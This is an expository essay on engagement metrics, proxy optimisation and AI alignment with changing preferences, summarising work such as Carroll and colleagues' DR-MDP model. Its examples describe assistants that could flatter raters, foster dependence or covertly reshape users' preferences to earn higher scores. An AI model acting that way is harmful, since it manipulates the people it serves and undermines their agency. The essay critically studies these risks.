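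E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

E[S] = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app. If E[S] would be negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero.

Rearranging the two formulas gives E[S] = v̄/(1 − q) − W·E[T]. The user's benefit is the total value of the session minus the value of the time spent, which is W per item. A change that lengthens sessions therefore helps the user only if it adds more than W in value for each extra item. Increasing moreishness alone lengthens sessions without adding value, so each extra item leaves the user worse off by W.

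Suppose W = 1, v̄ = 3 and q = 0.5, so that a session is worth 6 before subtracting the cost of time.

| Moreishness p | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The company sees only the middle column. Sessions become three times as long, which looks like success, until the user quits altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey". They prove that when only moreishness varies, the value of p that maximises engagement leaves the user with no net benefit.

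A company can also get longer sessions by improving its content. If it raised q to 0.6 and v̄ to 3.1 and kept p at 0, sessions would average 2.5 items and the user's benefit would rise from 4 to 5.25. If it raised only p, to one third, sessions would also average 2.5 items but the benefit would fall to 3.5, so a company that measured only session length could not tell the two cases apart.

Items that people can't put down may also be somewhat more valuable. Suppose that v̄ equals 3 + p. Sessions then get longer as p increases, but the benefit rises only from 4 at p = 0 to about 4.17 at p = 0.29, then falls, reaching zero at about p = 0.85.

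Engagement can be a misleading measure of what is good for the user even when system 1 plays no part. Suppose one set of instructional videos has v̄ = 4 and q = 0.5. A user watches two and gains 6. A padded series on the same subject has v̄ = 1.5 and q = 0.8, so the user watches five but gains only 2.5. An assistant that spread its advice over five replies when two would do could have the same effect. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, if the most engaging content is worse for the user than the best content available, it is either more moreish, or longer in span and lower in value.

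When no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling. Requests for spreadsheet formulas may be like this, but conversations about whether he is serious seem more like the chips.

Unlike a feed, a chat requires the woman to type something to get another reply, which gives system 2 a chance to intervene. In an extension of the model, users choose the next item from a menu. Having to choose interrupts system 1, but the previews can trigger it again. If each preview has a 20% chance of appealing to system 1, there is a 67% chance that at least one in a menu of five will. An assistant that ends each reply with a few suggested questions offers this kind of menu.

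Kleinberg and colleagues did not fit their model to data, but they suggest ways for a company to find out what sort of content it has. It could ask users how long they had wanted to stay and compare their answers with how long they stayed, or check whether people report less satisfaction after longer sessions. It could also insert a break and see who leaves, since users kept there only by system 1 will tend to go. For example, the woman's assistant could stop after the third reply and ask if she would like to continue tomorrow. These tests are based on the assumption that the user's preferences are fixed, which becomes doubtful over forty evenings.

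### Twitter's ranking in February 2023

Twitter, now called X, was unusually well suited to comparing engagement with what people say they want, because its users could see either a feed ranked by predicted engagement or the latest tweets from accounts they followed. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, audited the ranking over two weeks in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each person. They also fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants went through both sets in random order and reported how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

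Overall, people liked the engagement-ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked the engagement-ranked political tweets less than the chronological political ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The engagement-ranked tweets were also angrier (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more often hostile to the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24 on a combined measure).

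The ranking raised every emotion that Milli and colleagues measured, including readers' anger (by 0.27) and, to a lesser extent, their happiness (by 0.12). The researchers had predicted that it would leave people happier and less angry, reasoning that good moods bring users back.

Twitter's internal experiments had already found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based ranking. For political tweets, that ranking did worse on users' stated wishes, although time spent and stated wishes roughly agreed across all tweets. Both effects on stated wishes are small, and they describe one company's ranking in one month. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users as a whole. Still, the results are consistent with engagement being a decent guide to what users want for some content and a bad one for other content on the same screen.

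Stated wishes have problems too. When the team re-ranked each person's twenty or so tweets by what that person had asked for, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. If the woman's assistant asked which replies she wanted more of, she might sincerely choose the ones that agree with her.

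### What happens to whatever the proxy omits

A signal could be perfectly accurate about what it measures and still measure only some of what matters. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse what happens when a system optimises such a signal without limit.

In this model, the world has L attributes, and a person's utility U rises whenever any of them increases. Resources are limited, so once they are fully in use, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute i has a lowest possible value, b_i. The designer can include only J attributes in the proxy, fewer than L. The system improves the proxy step by step and eventually gets as close to its maximum as resources allow.

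If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Suppose it settled with an omitted attribute above that value. The system could then reduce that attribute slightly and use the freed resources to increase one in the proxy. That would raise the proxy, so the process could not have settled. This holds however much the omitted attribute matters to the person, because the proxy does not include it.

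According to the main theorem, optimisation will eventually push the person's utility below any given level, however low. This is true whichever attributes the proxy includes, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The theorem holds exactly when the set of feasible states above any given utility is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, a world pushed far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are a common reason for this, since each further unit of an attribute then adds less utility for the resources it takes.

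Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with a recommender whose designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. They tried every pair of these as the proxy, and each time optimisation eventually left the designer worse off than at the start.

### Nine units

A smaller example shows the turning point. Suppose the woman has 9 units of time and attention a week to divide among comfort (c), skill at handling difficult conversations (s) and human contact (h). The true value of her week is √c + √s + √h, so each good has diminishing returns. The proxy is √c, as if her thumbs-ups measured comfort exactly and nothing else. She begins with little comfort and a fair amount of the other two.

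| Comfort c | Skill s | Contact h | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.73 | 5.20 |
| 5.44 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 2.33 | 5.00 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

At the start, a little more comfort is worth twice as much to her as the same amount of skill or contact, because the slope of √x is 0.5 at 1 and 0.25 at 4. Raising the proxy therefore improves her week at first. At (3, 3, 3) the three slopes are equal, and her week is as good as 9 units can make it. Past that point, each gain in comfort adds less to her week than the lost skill and contact take away. When comfort reaches about 5.44, her week is only as good as it was at the start, though the proxy score is more than twice as high. When the proxy reaches its maximum, she is 40% worse off than at the start.

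Early gains in true value don't show that a proxy is safe, because a proxy that leaves things out can produce them too. A careful team that checked how its users were doing at (3, 3, 3) would find the proxy up by 73% and true value up by 4%. It might well conclude that the two rise together and optimise the proxy further.

Something similar may have happened on a small scale at Meta. Before training on hearts, Han and colleagues checked their predictor against ten earlier models, none of them trained directly on hearts, and found a correlation of 0.95 between predicted and actual changes in hearts. When the team then trained on the predictor, over-optimisation produced repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!", presumably because people like to put a heart on a goodbye. The version with a small weight on hearts lost very little on the team's helpfulness score, and the version with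 a larger weight lost more. Safety scores dropped in both. These losses are milder than the theorem's because helpfulness and safety were part of the objective throughout, but as in the theorem, the first gains came with the smallest losses.

A proxy can also fail by rewarding something extra. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a constructed case in which a system can reach a valuable goal through an intermediate step. Reaching the goal brings a large reward M, but the system must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy also gives a reward of M/20 for being at the intermediate step, the best policy is to stay there permanently, because a steady M/20 adds up to more than an occasional M. Calm could be an intermediate step for the woman, who might find it easier to ring the man once she has stopped panicking. An assistant given a small reward for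 every calm evening might get the most reward if she never rang him. The result depends on the goal being rewarded rarely, so it proves that a slight error in a proxy can have severe effects, but doesn't show how often real errors do.

### Where the theorem does not apply

Losses stay small if the omitted goods can't fall far. Suppose the woman's job keeps her skill from dropping below 2, and a sister who rings every Sunday does the same for her contact. Optimisation then ends at (5, 2, 2), where her true value is 5.06, slightly better than at the start. Skill and contact could fall further for someone without a job or a sister like this.

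The theorem also assumes that the goods compete for the same resources. Time with an assistant can replace time with friends, but it can also replace time spent lying awake. While the woman has spare hours, comfort can rise without reducing the other goods. How much comfort, skill and contact compete is an empirical question, and the answer surely varies between users.

Real training also stops well short of the maximum, because it penalises moving far from the starting model and developers end it after a limited number of steps. With luck, they would stop near (3, 3, 3). But the proxy rises smoothly through that point, so they would have to measure skill and contact to know they had reached it.

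Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two changes. First, the system could leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any gain in a suitably chosen proxy would be a real gain. They admit that this is hard when the attributes are numerous and mostly unknown. Second, people could keep revising the proxy to contain the attributes that currently add the most utility for the resources they use, and the system would take a short step before the next revision. In the nine-unit example, comfort is the right proxy at (1, 4, 4). At (3, 3, 3), no attribute adds more utility per unit than the others, so the system should stop.

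This second approach works only if the system wastes nothing and moves slowly compared with the people checking it. If it might waste resources, the safest policy in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. Someone also has to know what this woman is short of this month, which the chat logs didn't show.

### The retention objection

A subscription company has reason to look beyond immediate ratings, because users who end up exhausted or ashamed of their habit will cancel. On this argument, a firm that wants to keep its users for years has to look after them, and the gap between engagement and well-being comes from firms being short-sighted.

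Some evidence from recommender systems supports this. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook removed several quality filters, such as those against clickbait, for a random group of users. The group was more active by most measures after a month, but less active than everyone else after two years. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time fell by 0.5% over three weeks, then recovered and rose above that of a comparison group within three months.

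Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, model the argument with the equations ecologists use for predators and prey. Use grows when recommendations are good and shrinks otherwise. Interest corresponds to the prey, since heavy use depletes it and rest restores it. Let β be the pull of the recommendations and α the rate at which the habit fades without them. A system designed to maximise long-run use should suggest a break on a fraction 1 − 2α/β of visits, or never if that number is negative. If β is four times α, it should suggest a break on half of visits, and long-run use will be a third higher than with no breaks. In simulations based on a million film ratings, their method raised long-term engagement by about 6% over a policy with no breaks.

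A firm that maximised long-term engagement would therefore sometimes suggest that users take a break, which a firm that maximised engagement in the current session would never do. But Saig and Rosenfeld assume that long-term engagement is closely connected to well-being, and their simulations measure only engagement. A user whose β is less than twice her α gets no breaks, whether or not the habit is good for her.

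The two-system model provides a test of that assumption. Retention in the model depends on system 2, which keeps opening the app as long as the expected benefit is not negative. This protects the user from content with p above 0.8 in the earlier example. A patient firm that wants to maximise use will therefore choose p = 0.8, with six items per session and a net benefit of zero. The user comes back indefinitely but is no better off than if the app did not exist, and a retention target gives the firm no reason to offer her more.

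Differences between users offer some protection. Suppose a session is worth 6 to each of two users, but the first has empty evenings and a W of 1, while the second has friends to see and a W of 1.5. The first will put up with six items and the second with only four. A firm that has to give both the same content, and wants the most total use, will stop at four items, because keeping both users yields eight items of use and keeping only the first yields six. The first user then keeps a benefit of 2 because the firm needs to retain the second. In this example, personalisation removes that protection, because a firm that could tailor moreishness to each person would give the first user six items and the second four, leaving neither with any benefit.

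Competition makes the objection stronger. If a rival assistant is more useful, the woman's time is worth more elsewhere, so W rises and the firm has to offer shorter or better sessions. But an assistant that has stored two months of her history is harder to replace, so she may stay with it even if a newcomer would serve her better. The model also assumes that she judges the average benefit of a session correctly. If she overestimates it, she can keep returning even when her time would be better spent elsewhere.

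*Loneliness as a Case Study for Social Reward Misalignment*, by Adorno, Moharir and Kandala, simulates a user whose loneliness drifts over time and for whom repeated short-term comfort builds up hidden harm. Agents trained on engagement favoured immediate relief and did not reduce the underlying loneliness. The simulation assumed that repeated comfort causes harm, so the result isn't evidence that it does so in real people. It does illustrate how a user could have reason to keep returning without getting better.

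A firm that wanted long-run retention would still have trouble training for it. According to Cunningham and colleagues, experiments that decide whether to launch a feature typically run for one or two weeks, so Facebook's two-year reversal would have come too late to affect the decision. Han and colleagues looked at retention only up to the second week, and even so they warn that it can be much harder to predict from a model's replies than hearts are, so a firm will tend to train on hearts instead.

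## When the system changes the preferences it is judged by

A firm that trained its assistant for years of use would still rely on ratings from people the assistant may have changed, such as the woman once she is used to quick relief.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines how the mathematics of training changes when a system can alter the person who judges it. It opens with the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her get healthier and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. If the developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may do best by soothing her worries about her health, because that satisfies her more than constant encouragement to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt and approves of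 how she got there, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made her first request.

### A model in which the judge can change

Researchers usually describe a system that acts step by step as a Markov decision process, ⟨S, A, T, R⟩. S is the set of possible situations, and A is the set of actions open to the system. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in situation s leads to situation s′. R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step, and the system's actions cannot change the function R. A policy π chooses the actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward over a horizon of H steps.

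Carroll and colleagues drop that last assumption. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, is the tuple ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩. S and A mean what they did before, and the rest works as follows:

- θ is the person's cognitive state, meaning anything in them that affects how they evaluate the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Θ is the set of cognitive states that the person could reach under some policy.
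- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability of the next situation and the next cognitive state together, so an action can change the person as well as the world.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward that the person would give the step if they were in state θ.

A single step therefore has several scores, one for each cognitive state. This lets the model represent a person's wishes about times when they will be in a different state. For example, a sober guest might ask the host not to refill his glass later, even if he begs.

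In practice, θ is whatever a reward-learning method would infer about the person at that moment, so it includes moods and mistakes as well as settled preferences. A man who stops wanting breakfast after eating it has arguably not changed what he values, and Carroll and colleagues largely agree. But existing methods do not separate hunger, moods or mistakes from preferences, and developers have to work with what those methods produce.

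A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy maximises the expected total reward E[Σ R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})] for every θ in Θ. This means that the people the user could become disagree about what the system should do, so someone has to decide whose evaluation counts before any policy can be called the best. Treating θ as part of the situation doesn't avoid this decision, because the designer must still choose which cognitive state to use when scoring each step.

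The model measures influence against an *inaction policy*, π_noop, which always takes an action that does nothing. Let ξ^θ be the sequence of cognitive states the person passes through. A policy π influences the person if P(ξ^θ | π) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop), meaning that the system changes how the person is likely to develop. An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every optimal policy under it influences the person.

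Influence isn't necessarily bad under these definitions, which include teaching someone to read music and changes that the system causes as a side effect. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that a system may fail to act on an incentive because it had too little data or training.

The inaction policy is the weakest part of the model. A recommender could show posts in chronological order, but a chat assistant that says nothing to a frightened woman at eleven at night is not being neutral. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and argue for more caution about influence in settings where inaction is hard to define.

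### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The paper's main example has one situation, and Bob has two possible cognitive states. At each step, a system can show him conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. His scores are as follows.

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
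| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob never wants to see this material, even if he became a believer, while influenced Bob always wants to see it, even if he stopped believing. No policy satisfies both preferences, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose the designers score each step by the preferences Bob has at that step. Carroll and colleagues call this *real-time reward*, Σ R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}). It is appealing because the person at each moment is the one living through it. Bob starts in his natural state, so showing him conspiracy theories the first time scores −100. But it also changes his preferences, so each later showing scores +100. Over H steps, always showing them scores −100 + 100(H − 1), while never showing them scores 10H.

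| Horizon H | Always show | Never show | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 20 | Never show |
| 3 | 100 | 30 | Always show |
| 10 | 800 | 100 | Always show |

Mixing the two actions never scores higher than the better of these policies, so at any horizon above 2 the optimal system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keeps him one. Natural Bob would have given the same ten steps a score of −1,000.

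Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise total clicks come close to maximising real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. The same would be true of a chat assistant trained to maximise thumbs-ups over a long conversation.

A defender of real-time reward can say that if the reward numbers are right, Bob is better off as a believer, and our discomfort is a prejudice against conspiracy theorists. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes scores from different times can be added together, and that 100 points from influenced Bob mean as much as 100 from natural Bob. If the two Bobs were voting, natural Bob could report a stronger and stronger objection until influencing him no longer gave the higher total. Influenced Bob could then report more enthusiasm in reply, and the two could continue this way indefinitely.

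They also construct a case that is harder to defend. In his original state, a man scores inaction by the system at 5 and influence at 0. In his changed state, he scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. He prefers inaction by 5 points in both states, but gives both options higher scores after the change. Over ten steps, inaction earns 50. A system that influences him nine times and then stops earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. A hedonist could welcome this result if the scores measured pleasure on a common scale. If they are ratings, the system may only have made him rate more generously.

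### Judging by the preferences a person starts with

The designers could instead score every step by the preferences the person had at the start. This objective, *initial reward*, is Σ R_{θ_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), where θ_0 is the person's cognitive state at the first step. A developer who learns a user's preferences once and then trains a system on them over long simulated conversations does something similar. If the system starts with natural Bob, it leaves him alone, as most people would hope.

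If the system meets Bob after he has become a believer, the best policy is to show him conspiracy theories at every step. If he recovers, the best policy is to draw him back in, because the policy is scored by the preferences he had as a believer. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking Bob again from time to time may not help, since he will give the same answer if the system keeps him a believer. In their more ordinary example, Charlie tells a therapy chatbot what he likes while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot then encourages those patterns, even if he would have come to question them on his own. The note in our dater's memory profile that she prefers gentle answers could have a milder effect of the same kind.

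Initial reward can give a system a reason to change someone, even though later preferences don't count. Carroll and colleagues show this with a case adapted from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does not pursue it, though his assistant could motivate him to. If he did become a poet, he would hate the life.

Judged by Derek's initial preferences, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there, because he wanted a poet's life. Becoming a poet changes his preferences so that he scores each further step at −10, but only his initial preferences count. The assistant therefore moves Derek away from the preferences it serves. The harm has no limit, since the policy would stay the same if −10 were replaced with any lower number. Optimising real-time reward, which did so badly with Bob, would not push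 Derek into poetry.

Some people will side with the younger Derek, because an unhappy poet may still have achieved what he cared about most. But always siding with him would mean that later experience could never entitle Derek to change his mind.

### How far ahead the system looks

Influencing Bob pays only from the third step on, which suggests that a short horizon might be a remedy. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in one class of cases, long horizons do create the problem. The class has these conditions:

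- The setting is finite, and the person has exactly two cognitive states, an original and an influenced one.
- Every action has a certain outcome.
- The person moves to the influenced state only if the system takes a particular influencing action, in a situation that it is able to reach.
- The person can never go back.

Let a be the highest long-run average of real-time reward per step that any policy can earn without influencing the person, and let b be the average that some policy can earn after influencing them. By Theorem 1, if b is greater than a, then all optimal policies influence the person whenever the horizon is long enough. This is because influencing the person reduces reward by a fixed amount once, and the gain of b − a per step eventually adds up to more than that loss.

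Suppose an assistant gets an average of 0.6 thumbs-ups a night from the woman as she is, and could get 0.8 if she came to depend on reassurance. If making her dependent means losing 4 thumbs-ups along the way, influencing her yields a higher total once the horizon extends more than 20 nights past the change. A gain of 0.01 a night would also be enough if the horizon extended more than 400 nights past it.

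Real people have more than two cognitive states, react unpredictably and often recover, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. But its conditions are sufficient, not necessary. Bob's case does not meet them, because he returns to his natural state whenever the system stops, yet the system still scores higher by influencing him. The theorem also holds whether the influence is good or bad. For example, it applies to a tutor who bores a pupil for a month until she starts to enjoy mathematics.

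A short horizon causes a different failure, which Carroll and colleagues illustrate with clickbait. A trusting reader scores clickbait higher than news, but clickbait leaves the reader disillusioned, and a disillusioned reader gives lower scores from then on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trusting reader scores news at 2 and clickbait at 3, while a disillusioned reader scores everything at 1. A system that looks one step ahead compares 3 with 2 and serves clickbait. A system that looks two steps ahead compares 3 + 1 for clickbait first with 2 + 3 for news first, so it serves news and plans clickbait for the second step. If it replans at every step, it keeps postponing the clickbait and serving news.

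Lengthening the horizon therefore has three effects. The system can learn kinds of influence that take many steps, influence that lowers the score at first has more time to make up the loss, and long-term harm has more time to lower the score. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. According to Carroll and colleagues, the same change could in principle let a recommender discover how to form addictions, which takes many steps. They also build one example in which influence raises the score only at horizons from 6 to 15, and another in which it does so only at odd horizons. Both examples are contrived, but they rule out any general advice to lengthen or shorten the horizon.

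A system's planning horizon is not always clear, because repeated retraining can extend it. In 2016 YouTube chose each video separately, by how much it was predicted to add to watch time over the session, which looks like planning one step ahead. But each time a company retrains on data gathered under its latest policy, the predictions account for what that policy does later, and the next policy improves on it. Carroll and colleagues show that repeated rounds approach the result of planning for the whole session, provided the predictions are accurate and the setting is stable. A developer who scores single replies by whether the user is still active next month could therefore end up with a system that has a month-long planning horizon.

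### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose evaluation should count.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Motivating intuition | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step, as they are then | They are the one living through that moment | It can pay to turn the person into a higher scorer |
| Final reward | The person at the end, for all steps | People judge best in hindsight | Earlier objections count for nothing; influencing Bob pays even at a horizon of 1 |
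| Initial reward | The person at the start, for all steps | A system has no reason to change preferences that will not count | It locks Bob in and makes Derek miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been at each step without the system | People should be free to develop in their own way | It gives no credit for helping them develop better, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
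| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, under policies that leave their development unchanged | Rule out influence first, then serve the person as they are | It forbids good influence too, and often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | A system that ignores the future cannot plan to exploit it | It serves clickbait, and does worse at tasks that need planning |
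| Privileged reward | One chosen cognitive state, such as the person fully informed | Some judgements are better than others | Someone has to choose the state, and serving it can move the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every cognitive state the person could reach | No version of the person should lose because the system exists | Often only inaction passes |

Ordinary RLHF matches two entries in this table, depending on what counts as a step. If each word of a reply is a step, RLHF resembles final reward, because the rater judges the whole reply after reading it, in whatever state of mind it has left them. A flattering reply can then get a higher rating by putting the rater in a good mood. If each reply is a step, RLHF resembles myopic reward, because training optimises only for the next reply. Carroll and colleagues stress that these matches depend on simplifying assumptions. When paid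 raters supply the judgements, the incentive is to influence the raters rather than the users.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could obtain privileged reward, which seems to offer a solution because developers could learn what Alice truly wants and serve that. Obtaining it would require either a method that corrects her feedback for every bias, which researchers have shown to be impossible in general, or feedback given in an ideal state of knowledge and calm that no one ever reaches. Carroll and colleagues also doubt that a single true set of preferences underlies her changing ones.

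Their own proposal, ParetoUD, requires *unambiguous desirability* (UD). A policy π has this property if EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ, where EU_θ is the expected total reward as scored from cognitive state θ. This means the user must rate the system at least as good as no system from every cognitive state they could come to have. Among the policies that meet this condition, the designers choose one for which no alternative scores higher from one cognitive state without scoring lower from another. The idea comes from game theory, where a deal should leave every party at least as well off as if they had stayed out.

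The standard can permit a system to influence a user's preferences. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor now, Taylor as a cook and Taylor as a teacher would disagree about which career is best, but all three would agree that staying undecided is worst. The standard therefore permits the system to encourage either career, but doesn't determine which one.

In Bob's case, however, the standard permits only inaction. Natural Bob scores inaction at 10 and any showing of conspiracy theories at −100, so he is worse off under every policy that might show them. Influenced Bob would score inaction at −1,000 over ten steps, but that doesn't rule it out, because the standard excludes only policies that are worse than inaction. Apart from a privileged reward chosen to suit each case, only ParetoUD and constrained real-time reward avoid a bad outcome in all three cases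 of Bob, Derek and the clickbait reader. Both do so by recommending inaction each time, if ordinary news counts as inaction for the clickbait reader.

The standard becomes stricter as the system becomes more capable of changing people. Θ contains every cognitive state that the system could bring about, including those it never will, and the person in any one of those states has a veto. If months of flattery could turn the woman into someone who resents all probing questions, that possible future self can veto a helpful question tonight. The designers could remove her veto by declaring her evaluation illegitimate, but the standard was meant to avoid such declarations. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if nothing except inaction passes, it may be worth asking whether to build the system at all. Giving up a tutor or a therapy chatbot for this reason would be a serious loss, because these systems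 are meant to change people.

### The same numbers, a different verdict

Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which energises her, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When she is tired, she rates being left alone at 10 and being nudged at −100. When she is energised, she rates being left alone at −100 and being nudged at 100, and she wants the nudges even on days when she will be too tired to welcome them.

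Diana's numbers are identical to Bob's, yet many people who would leave Bob alone would nudge Diana. If they are right, no objective computed only from states, actions, probabilities and scores can give the correct answer in both cases, because its inputs are the same in both.

One could reply that the model leaves out the relevant facts, such as that exercise is healthy and the conspiracy theories are false. Carroll and colleagues partly accept this, but they doubt that designers could specify everything relevant for a system that handles all sorts of people and topics. They also expect methods for learning rewards to return similar numbers for morally different cases in practice. Others might say that nudging Diana is paternalistic and that both should be left alone, which would preserve the formula but rule out most coaching.

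*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a standard based only on satisfying expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that gets compliance by shaping what they want. It recommends borrowing formal models of layered and changing preferences from economics and political science. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) observes that even pluralist fine-tuning methods treat preferences as uniform and static. It also quotes the philosopher Marcus Arvan, who in 2024 called alignment "a quixotic and potentially dangerous fantasy". Carroll and colleagues are less pessimistic. They say that people generally manage to help one another in acceptable ways, even without a theory of how to help someone whose wishes are changing.

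### Telling legitimate change from undue influence

People use information missing from the scores when they judge that a teacher has helped a pupil and a cult has harmed a recruit. Philosophers have proposed several tests to make such judgements explicit.

**Adaptation to poor options.** In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed *adaptive preferences*, which people form without meaning to. In the fable behind the title, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. One could refuse to count preferences that a person has only because better options seemed out of reach. This would exclude the woman's preferences if she stopped wanting a man who answers her messages because she had given up on finding one, or if she preferred the assistant's company because her friends had stopped calling.

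But people also adapt wisely. A runner with ruined knees who comes to love swimming has changed her preferences to fit her options, and it would be odd to say her pleasure in swimming doesn't count. Philosophers have defended adaptive preferences by arguing that changing what one wants need not be irrational. To use the test, a developer would have to distinguish the swimmer from the fox, even though both sincerely report that they like what they can get.

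Economists have tried related filters, such as leaving out choices made under addiction, or "laundering" preferences to remove the effects of bias. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) objects that each filter depends on an outside judgement about what human flourishing or authenticity is, because a ranking of options doesn't show why the person ranks them that way. Filters can also only remove preferences, so they can discard the woman's late-night ratings but can't give the assistant a better aim.

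**Later endorsement.** L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. This standard suits education and therapy, where people often can't appreciate at the start what they stand to gain. Someone with a phobia may dread every session and be grateful a year later. Diana's trainer also meets this standard.

So does the system that converted Bob. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew pointed out that an illegitimate nudge may produce the approval that is supposed to justify it. He suggested a stronger condition, that people judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. Unambiguous desirability extends this condition to long sequences of actions. Both conditions risk ruling out too much, because tired Diana says no beforehand and the person with the phobia might too.

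Pettigrew's version is somewhat more lenient than it looks, because he distinguishes what a person values at one moment from their overall judgement, which gives some weight to what they value at other times. When Diana is tired, she may hate the thought of exercise and still agree, all things considered, that what she will want tomorrow should count. Pettigrew thinks that people facing a decision that will change them can take a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves value. Carroll and colleagues consider this a real advance but ask where the weights would come from. If a person reset the weights at each decision, their plans could become inconsistent. Edna Ullmann-Margalit was more pessimistic, and argued that a decision big enough to change the self has no rational basis, since it changes the standards by which the person would judge it.

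A user's later judgement of an assistant's behaviour is probably more useful for detecting mistakes than for justifying what the assistant did. If the woman looks back in a month and wishes it had behaved differently, something has very likely gone wrong. Her approval, though, is evidence that it behaved well only to the extent that the assistant didn't produce that approval.

The remaining option is to look at how people's preferences changed instead of what they were before and after. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) takes this approach to moral judgements that shift between sessions. If a later answer reflects a better-formed view, training should follow it. If people answered without deliberating over all the information available, there is a case for ignoring that answer. A developer can give more weight to legitimate changes, whereas random inconsistency calls for training that is robust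 to noise. But the developer must first find out what caused the change, and the ratings look alike in both cases.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* examines four features that a definition of manipulation by an AI could use: whether the system has an incentive to change the person, whether it acts with something like intent, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. Covertness fits the ordinary sense of manipulation well. A person who doesn't know that someone is trying to change them cannot consent or resist. If covertness is the test, the assistant may tell the woman that it thinks she should ask the man where she stands, but may not steer her into asking by choosing which of her memories to bring up.

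Covertness is difficult to use as a test for bad influence because hardly anyone understands how these systems work, so almost all of their influence is covert to some degree. Asking people whether a system tried to change them can prompt them to say yes. Hidden influence can also be fairly benign, as when a country makes organ donation the default on a form and registrations rise. Open influence can be bad, as it would be if a companion app told users it was designed to become their only friend.

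Intent is harder to establish in a machine than in a person. One proposal is to change the setting and see whether the system adjusts its behaviour to keep its influence. A test of harm also needs a baseline. If the baseline is the person as they were at the start, every lasting change counts as harm, including learning the news. If it is how the person would have developed without the system, someone has to estimate that development, which might not have been good either.

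Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, would focus on how the change affects a person's power to control their own future. They argue that designers should measure this power separately and penalise its loss, because a system that satisfies people's intentions can also reshape those intentions, and so may not protect that power. In their simulations, truthful, non-coercive advisers could drastically alter the simulated people's goals, even when the advisers' influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. The simulated people were simple learning programs, so the result shows a possible mechanism but doesn't estimate how often it occurs. The proposal explains what is wrong with an assistant that leaves the woman unable to write her own messages, even if she no longer wants to. It handles commitments less well, because someone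 who marries or takes a vow gives up options on purpose, and few people would count that as damage.

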